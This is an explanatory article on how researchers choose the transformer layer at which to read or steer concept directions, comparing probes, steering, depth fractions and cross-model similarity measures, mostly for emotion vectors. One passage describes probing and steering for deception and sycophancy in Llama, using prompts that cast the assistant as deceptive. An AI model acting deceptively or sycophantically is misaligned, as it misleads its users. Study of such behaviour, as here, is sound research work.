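# Choosing the layer at which to read a direction in a transformer, and matching layers between models and studies

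## What a direction is, and why it has to be read at a particular layer

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of one or several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them, and then predicts the next token. The vectors' values as they pass through the layers are the model's activations.

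Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to a direction among a model's activations. The direction is a vector, and an activation lies further along it when the text has more of the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one for the truth of simple factual statements. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotion labels from twelve small models. Each vector comes from the activations at a particular layer. The models in Jeong's study have 24 to 32 layers, so each model has 24 to 32 candidates for the "afraid" vector, one per layer. The angles and distances that a study reports depend on which candidate the researcher picks.

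### The residual stream

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an output and adds it on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

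$$h^{\text{mid}}_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h^{\text{mid}}_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, the vector it starts with, and attention also takes the vectors of earlier tokens as input. The running vector is called the residual stream, and researchers usually credit this view of the transformer to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Current models rescale the vector before each part receives it, but the stream itself carries the unscaled values.

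Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the stream after layer $\ell$ equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. The stream vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can extract a concept vector after any layer.

### Difference of means and probes

The simplest way to extract one needs a set of texts with the concept and a comparison set without it. The researcher runs both through the model, records the stream at layer $\ell$ (at one token, or averaged over several), and subtracts one average from the other:

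$$d_\ell = \mu^{+}_\ell - \mu^{-}_\ell$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, which can be nearly everything. Jeong took twenty unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", and measured the mean cosine between their activations. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.) The mean ranged from 0.49 in the chat version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Without a subtraction, any two concept vectors in that Gemma model would look almost identical.

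Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the update rule carries over to the difference of means:

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \Delta\text{Attn}_\ell + \Delta\text{MLP}_\ell$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average output of that part on the concept texts minus its average output on the comparison texts. So the direction exists at every layer, and it changes whenever a layer writes something different for the two sets. A case from Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, makes this concrete. They looked for a deception direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with pairs of prompts that contain the same true fact, word for word; only the system prompt differs, describing the assistant as honest in one and as deceptive in the other. They recorded activations over the fact alone. The embeddings there are identical, so the difference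 starts at exactly zero, and attention to the system prompt has to bring in all of the direction that they later read. How far the vector rotates as further layers add to it is a matter for measurement.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ and outputs $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, the probability that the text has the concept ($\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1). Researchers often use the weight vector as a direction, but it generally differs from the difference of means, which points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Logistic regression is fitted to separate the groups as well as possible, and the vector that does this may not be parallel to the line between the centres.

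Marks and Tegmark explain when this happens. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, and the statements vary in that feature whether or not they are true. The feature then adds noise to any score along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts its weight vector to cancel the noise. They prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for true and false statements, the weight vector points along $\Sigma^{-1} d$. For example, in two dimensions, let $d = (1, 0)$ and let the other feature spread the activations along $(1, 1)$, so that $\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. Then $\Sigma^{-1}d$ points along $(2, -1)$, and its cosine with $d$ is 0.89. Two studies of the same model and texts could therefore report truth directions at layer 15 that are 27 degrees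 apart.

The two vectors also differ in how well they change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added each vector to the activations of false statements to make the model label them true, and subtracted it from those of true statements to make the model label them false. They scored the result from 0 (nothing changed) to 1 (the model was as confident as for a real statement of the other kind). In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions taken from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse, while logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19. In the 70B model the gap mostly closed, and logistic regression scored higher for turning true into false, 0.99 to 0.89. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the difference of means changed the model's answers more for deception and high-stakes situations, although logistic regression detected both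 better on unfamiliar data, and they found the reverse pattern for sycophancy.

### Steering

These interventions are examples of steering: adding a multiple of a direction to the stream while the model runs, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha d$, and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $d$, so Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that $\alpha = 1$ moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it. Although layers only add to the stream, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the state at later layers is not the old state plus the added vector, because every later layer receives a changed input and responds to it non-linearly. Whether steering works at a given layer therefore has to be tested. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in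 Language Models*, reviews findings that steering works on average for many behaviours but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

### Depth fractions

Researchers compare models with different numbers of layers by converting each layer number to a depth fraction, the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Jeong's layer 9 of 26 is at 34.6% and layer 11 of 28 is at 39.3%. Bajwa and Poesio's layer 12 of 32 is at 37.5%.

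There are other reasonable ways to compute a layer's fractional depth. For layer 31 of a 46-layer model, counting from 0, dividing the index by the number of layers gives 31/46 = 0.674. Dividing by the highest index instead, so that the last layer comes out as exactly 1, gives 31/45 = 0.689. Using the number of layers that have written to the stream by that point gives 32/46 = 0.696. These values differ by about one layer in this model, but the gap grows when they are used to find the matching layer of a deeper one. Multiplying them by 80 for an 80-layer model gives layers 54, 55 and 56. The fractions differ much more in a 12-layer model, where layer 8, counting from 0, is at 0.667, 0.727 or 0.750. Some software also stores the embedding as entry 0, which moves every layer's index up by one.

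A depth fraction given to three decimal places is accurate only to about one layer, unless the paper also gives the layer's index, the total number of layers and where the count starts.

### Three senses of "where"

Researchers who ask at which layer a model represents a concept may be measuring any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

One way to choose a layer is to find where a probe can decode the concept. Bajwa and Poesio ran a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers of their model and kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which is the probability that a random text with the behaviour scores higher than a random text without it. For deception that was layer 12, but the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so layer 12 scored at most 0.004 higher than any other layer in that range. Such a broad plateau is unsurprising because each layer adds its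 output to the residual stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it.

Another option is the layer where the concept vectors are well organised. Jeong defines a model's "best layer" as the one where the 21 emotion vectors are furthest apart, measured by the lowest mean cosine over all pairs. These layers fell between 25% and 58% of depth. But this criterion may be picking the layer where the vectors are most even in length, rather than the layer where the emotions are most distinct. Jeong first subtracts the mean of the 21 vectors from each of them, so that they sum to zero. Any 21 vectors of equal length that sum to zero have a mean pairwise cosine of exactly −1/20, however they are arranged, and unequal lengths can only raise that value.

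Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one axis, and the negated versions separate along the same axis in the opposite direction. Further up, the two sets separate along perpendicular axes, and in later layers these axes line up. A separate probe for each set could do well at all of these depths, but a single truth direction works for both sets only in the later layers.

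The remaining sense is the layers at which changing the direction changes the output. Bajwa and Poesio steered each layer in turn, measured how far the model's answers to a question about the behaviour shifted, and chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Layer where the probe reads best (of 32) | Layers where steering has most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (37.5%) | 11–15 |
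| High-stakes situations | 20 (62.5%) | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 (59.4%) | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best layer for reading is nine or ten layers above the best layer for intervening. A plausible explanation is that many later layers can still act on a vector added early, whereas a probe works best once the layers have finished assembling the signal. The exact gaps may not carry over, because these results come from one 8B model and both sets of layers were chosen using only difference-of-means directions. Steering can also change one kind of output much more than another. On new deception scenarios, it shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive but left the replies it wrote nearly as honest or dishonest as before.

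### Comparing vectors, and comparing arrangements of vectors

Within one model, it is legitimate to take the cosine between the direction at layer 12 and the direction at layer 20, because both vectors have the same number of entries and entry 500 in each is the same slot of the same running sum (the residual stream). For this reason, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the stream as a whole. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one whose average cosine with the others is highest.

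Cosine similarity can't meaningfully compare directions from two different models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has a stream of 1,536 numbers and Llama 3.2 3B has one of 3,072, so the cosine between their vectors is undefined. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 4,096, so the cosine can be computed, but it is meaningless because entry 500 in one model has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as the lack of any natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Suppose we rotate all the activations between two linear steps of a network, and rotate the weights of the next step to compensate. The output and every angle between concepts inside the network stay the same. But the cosine between the old "afraid" vector and the rotated one can now be anything from −1 to 1, and for a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions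 it will typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Comparing the vectors themselves requires a map from one model's space to the other's.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does not need the map because it compares tables of distances between activity patterns. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing the patterns directly would require deciding which neuron in one subject corresponds to which in another. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces the idea with the street plans of Madison and São Paulo, which may have similar layouts even though the cities differ greatly in size. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the basic form of the table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), as square and symmetric, with a row and a column for every stimulus, zeros on the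 diagonal, and the dissimilarity between two patterns in each other cell. RSA correlates the off-diagonal cells of one table with those of another.

Here is an example with three concepts. Model A has a two-dimensional stream, with happy = (1, 0), calm = (0.8, 0.6) and afraid = (−0.6, 0.8). Model B has three dimensions, with happy = (0, 1, 0), calm = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and afraid = (0.6, −0.8, 0). No cosine between an A vector and a B vector exists. Within each model, take the distance to be 1 minus the cosine, and add a model C that places calm close to afraid:

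| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy–calm | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| calm–afraid | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| happy–afraid | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.20 |

The pairs are in the same order in A and B, so their rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1, although none of the distances match. The correlation between A and C is −0.5. Three concepts are too few for real use, because three pairs have only six possible orders and a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Jeong's 21 labels give 210 pairs. Each vector appears in 20 of these pairs, so they are not independent, and Jeong therefore reports no p-values from standard tests.

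Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does a similar job with inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers and networks. Put the activations of the first model in a matrix $X$ and those of the second in $Y$, with one row per text (the same texts in the same order) and each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

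$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a more intuitive reading: write out the table of inner products between all pairs of texts for each model, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's activations leaves the inner products as they were, since $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$ for any rotation $U$, and the denominator takes out overall scale.

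Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose an index that does not ignore every stretching and shearing of the space. They prove that an index that did could not distinguish between any two representations with at least as many dimensions as examples. A few dozen concept vectors in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions easily meet that condition.

CKA and RSA scores are not interchangeable. On the three toy models, CKA is 0.98 for A and B and 0.49 for A and C, even though the rank correlation for A and C was negative. Two models can therefore have a CKA of about 0.5 and still differ in which concepts are close together.

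Both methods remove the need for a common coordinate system, but researchers still have to choose a layer in each model. For example, Jeong reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the emotion vectors at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and those at layer 11 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B.

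## The case for fixing the depth in advance

Jeong chose layer 15 in one model and layer 11 in the other by scoring every layer and keeping the best. A simpler policy is to fix a depth fraction before seeing any results and read every model at that depth. Sofroniew and colleagues took this approach in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), where they extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. They describe the layer they read only as "about two-thirds of the way through the model" and don't give the total number of layers. Hollowell had only that description of the layer to work from when repeating the study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026).

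Hollowell gives no reason for preferring two-thirds to 60% or 70%. He does report that Sofroniew and colleagues compared the arrangement of the emotions at fourteen evenly spaced layers. They found it stable through the middle and late layers, including the two-thirds layer, except for arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is). Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Claude, the first component follows valence (how pleasant an emotion is), but arousal corresponds to a mix of the second and third, and that mix changes with the layer.

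### One layer, chosen before the results

If the layer is fixed in advance, a statistic that is pure noise has a 5% chance of passing a significance test at the 5% level. If a researcher instead tests every layer of a 46-layer model, and the noise is independent between layers, the chance that at least one layer passes is $1 - 0.95^{46}$, or about 91%. Real layers are far from independent, because each one adds to the same stream, so the true chance is lower, but finding out how much lower requires further analysis.

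A free choice of layer can also reverse a finding. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, tests the prediction that the first component's share of the variance rises with model size. Hollowell already had results for the 27B base model when he registered the prediction and the rule for choosing the layer, but he had not yet extracted vectors from the other five models. At the two-thirds layer, the share fell from 31.6% in the 2B base model to 26.7% in the 27B base model. But the 27B model's share is 43.0% at layer 10, and someone free to choose that layer could have compared it with the 2B model's 31.6% and reported that the prediction was correct.

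The same freedom to choose a layer would make a replication hard to fail. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation between the second component and human ratings of arousal runs from −0.41 at layer 26 to 0.74 at layer 38. The correlation in Claude is 0.66, and a researcher who searched Gemma's layers for a match would have a good chance of finding one even if the two models represent arousal differently.

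A fractional depth is also more practical for closed models because outsiders can use it. Nobody without access to Claude's activations can sweep its layers to see where a signal peaks, and a layer number would be useless without the total. Layer numbers can mislead even when the total is known. Hollowell points out that Sun and colleagues (2026) display their circular arrangement of emotions at layer 31 of a 32-layer Llama model, while his own layer 31 is about two-thirds of the way up a 46-layer model.

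"About two-thirds" is imprecise. In a 46-layer model, it could mean layer 30, 31 or 32, which are at 65%, 67% and 70% of depth. A preset fraction also protects only against choices made after the commitment. A researcher who privately tried several fractions before announcing one could still have picked the one with the best results, so a dated registration like the one in the follow-up is better evidence than a statement that the layer was fixed beforehand.

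### Repeating the Claude study on Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories, so Hollowell rebuilt the corpus from their published prompt and topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each of the 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. He read a sample of 300 and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. No story in the sample used the emotion's name.

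He then ran the stories through Gemma and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point a story has usually established its emotion. For each emotion, he averaged over its stories and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions, so "afraid" is compared with the whole corpus. Finally, to filter out patterns that have little to do with emotion, he ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the principal components that account for half of the variation among them, and removed those components from every emotion vector.

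Two-thirds of 46 is 30.67, so he read layer 31. He took this depth and every other setting that the Claude study discloses from the original, and tuned none of them to make the models agree.

Hollowell also listed what would have counted as failure. The leading components might not have separated valence from arousal, the emotions might have fallen in the wrong parts of the plane or formed no coherent families, or the arrangement might not have reappeared in the vectors' activity on other text. The last condition tested the layer choice by requiring the arrangement to become stable over a range of layers that included layer 31. He set no numerical thresholds for any of these conditions, which leaves more room for judgement than the fixed layer might suggest.

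The main comparison uses ratings of valence and arousal that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | 95% interval for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% | |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13.4% | |
| First component with valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
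| Second component with arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

Hollowell shuffled the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as either of Gemma's. Both of Claude's correlations lie within Gemma's intervals, so the gap of 0.09 for valence could be sampling variation. The intervals are wide because there are only 45 emotions, so they are also compatible with a substantial difference between the models. If there is one, its cause can't be identified from this study, because Gemma here is a base model, trained only to predict text, while Claude is a trained assistant from another company, and the two were given different stories.

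### Why the arousal match does not count as a replication

At layer 31 alone, arousal is the closer of the two correlations, 0.67 against 0.66. Hollowell still declines to call it replicated, because he also required each axis to hold up across different numbers of emotions and different depths.

Valence passes both tests, and its correlation is around 0.45 to 0.55 in the early layers and stays high from layer 27 to layer 43. Arousal fails both. When he recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Arousal's correlation also changed sign between layers. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, he fixed it at every layer with the same list of agitated and calm emotions, but the correlation was still +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it became reliably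 positive only from layer 27 onward.

The layers where the sign flips still carry arousal information, but it is divided differently between the second and third components. At layer 26, the two components together predict the arousal ratings with a multiple correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.41 for the second component alone. Sofroniew and colleagues described the same kind of mixing in Claude, so Claude's arousal axis might well fail this requirement too. Gemma's failure therefore mostly reflects how stable an arousal axis is, and it is weak evidence that Claude and Gemma differ.

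Fixing the layer in advance stopped anyone from picking a flattering value here, but only a sweep showed that the value would not hold at other layers.

### How much the exact layer mattered

The sweep also tested whether layer 31 was a reasonable choice. At each layer, Hollowell tabulated the cosines between all 14,535 pairs of emotion vectors. He then took the cosine between that table and the one for layer 31. He also listed each emotion's five nearest neighbours at the two layers, and divided the number of emotions on both lists by the number on at least one. His averages over six ranges of layers are below. For arousal, the values before layer 27 ignore the sign.

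| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Top-5 neighbour overlap | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Layers 27 to 34 are close to interchangeable, so a researcher who read "about two-thirds" as layer 29 or layer 33 would have found nearly the same arrangement. An average overlap of 0.95 means that about 85% of emotions keep the same five neighbours, if no emotion swaps more than one. The average includes layer 31 compared with itself, which always scores 1. Without that comparison, the average is about 0.94.

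The similarity scores should be read against a baseline of about 0.88, because vectors built from the embeddings alone, before any layer has run, already score 0.882 against layer 31. On that scale, the 0.949 in the last five layers is a considerable departure. Neighbouring layers are also similar nearly everywhere in this model, and even the least similar pair, layers 21 and 22, scores 0.94. Comparing a chosen layer with the next one up is therefore a weak test, and a run of eight layers at 0.999 is much better evidence.

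Other preset depths would have done worse. A rule of 40% gives layer 18, in a range where the valence correlation averages 0.48 instead of 0.74. A rule of 50% gives layer 23, in the middle of the transition. In Gemma 2 27B, middle layers and later-middle layers give different results, although people often speak of reading "middle or later-middle layers" as one choice.

Individual statistics can also change between layers whose overall similarity is high. The similarity to layer 31 barely changes between layers 27–34 and layers 35–40, but the average arousal correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.73. Readers can check other statistics on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, because Hollowell, in *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, released the vectors for all 46 layers, with layer 31 marked as the "analysis layer of record".

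### Where the habit came from

A depth of two-thirds was an unsurprising choice in 2026, because researchers had been reading concepts from the middle and later layers for some years. The difference-of-means construction had spread through work on reading and steering models, for which Hollowell cites Zou and colleagues (2023) and Panickssery (formerly Rimsky) and colleagues (2024). On emotion, he cites Tak and colleagues (2025), who found that open models infer emotions mainly around the middle layers; Zhang and Zhong (2025), who reported that the geometry of emotion peaks in mid-network; and Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), who found a representation in later layers that was consistent across datasets.

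There were also more general reasons to avoid the earliest and final layers. The earliest layers have had little chance to combine information from different tokens. The final layers specialise in producing the next token. Hollowell supports this second point by citing Voita and colleagues (2019) and a 2024 paper by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark on whether inference proceeds in stages. He also cites the 2024 paper, among other studies, for information becoming decodable about halfway up the layers.

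A preset fraction is, in effect, the result of other people's layer sweeps on other models, so it can be independent of the new data but may not suit the new model.

Later evidence from the Gemma 2 family supports reading at two-thirds depth. Hollowell applied one rule, two-thirds of the number of layers rounded to the nearest whole number, to base and instruction-tuned models of three sizes, which gave layer 17 of 26, layer 28 of 42 and layer 31 of 46. In all six models, both axes correlated with the human ratings more strongly than chance would explain, at 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. The arrangement settled about a quarter of the way up in the two smaller sizes and halfway up in the largest, so two-thirds was past that point in every model. However, the models share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so the six results are closer to one independent result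 than to six.

### When a borrowed fraction misses

The obvious objection is that a depth that suits Claude may not suit another model. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, report that valence structure peaks at layer 16 in Gemma-4-E4B and then fades, whereas in Apertus-8B it builds gradually and stabilises around layer 20. In a model like Gemma-4-E4B, a researcher who honestly followed a rule to read at a late layer could mistake a clear signal for a weak one.

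Even a suitable fraction can leave a choice between layers. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33. The registered rule rounds this down to layer 17, but a rule that took the first layer at or above two-thirds would give layer 18, and both fit "about two-thirds". Hollowell anticipated this and registered layer 18 as a check. In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18.

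Reading the 2B model at layer 18 instead of layer 17 removes nearly all of an apparent effect of model size. The arousal correlation rises by 0.168 from the 2B to the 27B base model when the 2B model is read at layer 17, and by 0.012 when it is read at layer 18. Neither rise passed the registered significance test. But an additional analysis, which accounted for the same 45 emotions entering both correlations, gave a p-value of about 0.00001 at layer 17 and 0.50 at layer 18. A reader who saw only the layer 17 result would have had good reason to believe larger models represent arousal better.

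I think the most likely explanation is again how the information about arousal is divided between components. At the two-thirds layers, the second and third components together predict arousal about equally well in all six models, with multiple correlations between 0.725 and 0.750. So the second component may contain more of the same information in the larger models, and the same may be true of the 2B model one layer later.

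Despite these problems, fixing the layer in advance is still better than choosing it after seeing the results. A researcher can keep the preset layer for the main result and report the same statistic at the layers around it, which takes almost no extra computation once the activations for every layer are stored. If the neighbouring values agree, the preset was harmless. If they don't, as with arousal in the 2B model, the reader knows to distrust the comparison, and the researcher could not have picked the layer with the more attractive number.

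The check has to cover the statistic that the study reports, because a general measure of stability can miss the problem. In the 2B base model, the tables of cosines at the sampled layers in the upper half of the network correlate with one another at 0.99 on average, but the arousal correlation moved by 0.157 in a single layer. The result of a check that spans several layers can also depend on just one of them. Two comparisons between models in the follow-up passed their preset thresholds only because of the last layer of the 27B base model, so Hollowell recommends repeating any such comparison with one layer left out at a time.

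His own reporting falls slightly short of this standard. In the registration for the 2B model, he promised results for layer 18 "and a small ±band" around the chosen layer, but the paper gives only layer 18. It also omits the registered comparison of each emotion's neighbours across layers, although the results are in the released files. For future work on arousal, he proposes scoring held-out emotions over a range of depths fixed in advance, rather than at a single layer.

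## The case for reading where the signal peaks

Reading at a preset depth can miss the signal, as reading at a late depth would in Gemma-4-E4B. The alternative is to measure the signal at every layer of the model being studied and read the concept at the layer where the signal is clearest.

For social bias probes, a preset layer can be far from the best one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) scanned GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, which have 12 layers each, and found that the last layer was never the best. In five of the eight combinations of model and type of bias, the best was layer 1 or 2, whereas a two-thirds rule would have picked layer 8. This is probably because the evidence of bias lay in particular words, and information about individual words is strongest in early layers. The paper recommends scanning each model, which takes one run over the texts and a few probe fits.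 However, the gains were modest. Reading the best layer instead of the last one added 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC out of 100, and on an easier dataset the probes scored almost perfectly at every depth.

### Averages over BERT's layers

Researchers were asking where a model holds a given kind of information well before anyone extracted emotion vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the 24 layers of BERT-large, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They tested eight kinds of linguistic information, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Instead of picking a best layer, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers and let training set the weights $s_\ell$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they have an average position, which Tenney and colleagues call the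 centre of gravity:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The centre of gravity, a weighted average of the layers, can land on a layer that the probe hardly uses. If half the weight is on layer 4 and half on layer 20, the centre of gravity is layer 12.

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. Writing $\Delta_\ell$ for the improvement from layer $\ell$, they defined the expected layer as

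$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Both measures put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the model can resolve most examples early from simple cues but needs later layers for the hard ones.

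The two measures also use different data, with the improvements computed on an evaluation set and the weights learned only from training data. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), a follow-up on a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, cautions that such weights do not indicate how important a layer is for unseen data.

### Several measures, several peaks

Later work has mostly replaced these averages with a single peak layer, but researchers define the peak in different ways. Many use the accuracy or AUROC of a probe. Others measure how well two classes separate. For example, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) favours layers where the activation differences between sycophantic and other inputs are widely spread, with few close to zero. For emotions, researchers can also use the correlation with human ratings, the length of the concept vectors, or, as Jeong does, the lowest mean cosine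 between those vectors.

Hollowell's sweep of Gemma 2 27B includes two of these measures and the share of variance explained by the first principal component, all computed from the same 171 emotion vectors.

| Measure | Peak layer (of 46) | Depth | Value at the peak | Value at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | 10 | 22% | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| Correlation with valence ratings | 34 | 74% | 0.749 | 0.720 |
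| Correlation with arousal ratings | 38 | 83% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mean vector length | 45 (the last) | 98% | – | – |

The first and last of these peaks are 35 layers apart, and neither is a good layer for reading emotion. At layer 10 the emotions line up most strongly along a single axis, but that axis matches human valence ratings less well than the first axis does in later layers, and the second axis correlates with arousal at −0.28. The first axis's share of the variance is lowest in layers 27 to 34, where both axes match the ratings well. Choosing layers by how much one axis dominates therefore gives the wrong layers for studying valence and arousal together.

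The peak in vector length probably reflects the growth of the residual stream. The average activation length in this model grows from about 940 at layer 0 to 42,900 at the last layer, and differences between activations tend to grow with it. Dividing the length of each concept vector by the average activation length at the same layer would remove much of this effect.

The peaks for valence and arousal are more informative, and two properties may be clearest at different depths. But the correlation for valence at layer 31 is within 0.03 of its peak, a small difference with 45 emotions. For arousal, the split between the second and third components matters again, because together they reach a multiple correlation of 0.81 at layer 40, against 0.73 for the second alone.

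### A consistent signal that does not separate right from wrong

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show in *Correctness Is a Direction* how a signal-to-noise ratio can mislead as a general-purpose measure. They wanted a direction that would pick the right answer to a multiple-choice science question. They ran the model on the question followed by one answer, recorded the activation at the last token and scaled it to length 1.

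From 50 questions they computed two directions. The "standard" direction is the average activation with the correct answer minus the average with no answer. The "contrastive" direction subtracts the average over the wrong answers instead. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across questions, averaged over dimensions. To test a direction, they scored all four answers to a new question by their dot product with it and chose the answer with the highest score.

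These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Depth fraction | Layer | Standard: signal-to-noise | Standard: accuracy | Contrastive: signal-to-noise | Contrastive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 | 43.4 | 29.4% | 8.1 | 44.2% |
| 0.70 | 11 | 38.5 | 24.0% | 7.6 | 40.2% |
| 0.75 and 0.80 | 12 | 36.4 | 58.0% | 35.9 | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 14 | 35.7 | 33.6% | 7.2 | 38.4% |

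The fractions 0.75 and 0.80 share a row because both round down to layer 12. The standard direction has its highest signal-to-noise ratio at layer 9, where its accuracy is barely above guessing. Its accuracy is highest at layer 12. Armstrong and colleagues explain that this direction mostly captures the change that occurs when any answer, right or wrong, follows the question. The ratio is high because that change is very consistent.

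The figures for layer 12 may be wrong. For the contrastive direction, the highest-scoring answer is correct on 53.2% of questions and the lowest-scoring answer on 54.0%. Each question has only one correct answer, so the two figures cannot add up to more than 100% unless many scores are tied. In a separate comparison in the paper, also with 50 calibration questions, the standard direction's accuracy at this layer is 28.0% instead of 58.0%, a difference too large to be sampling error. Without layer 12, the standard direction's accuracy peaks at layer 14, where its signal-to-noise ratio is lowest, so the two measures still conflict.

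Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer on 20% of the data and reported accuracy on the other 80%, rather than using the sweep's maximum as their main result. For this model they chose layer 9, where the contrastive direction scored 44.7% on the remaining questions, compared with 35.0% for picking the answer the model considered most probable. If the selection set was 100 of the sweep's 500 questions, each layer's accuracy on it had a standard error of about five percentage points, so layer 9 could have scored higher than layer 12 even if layer 12 was really better.

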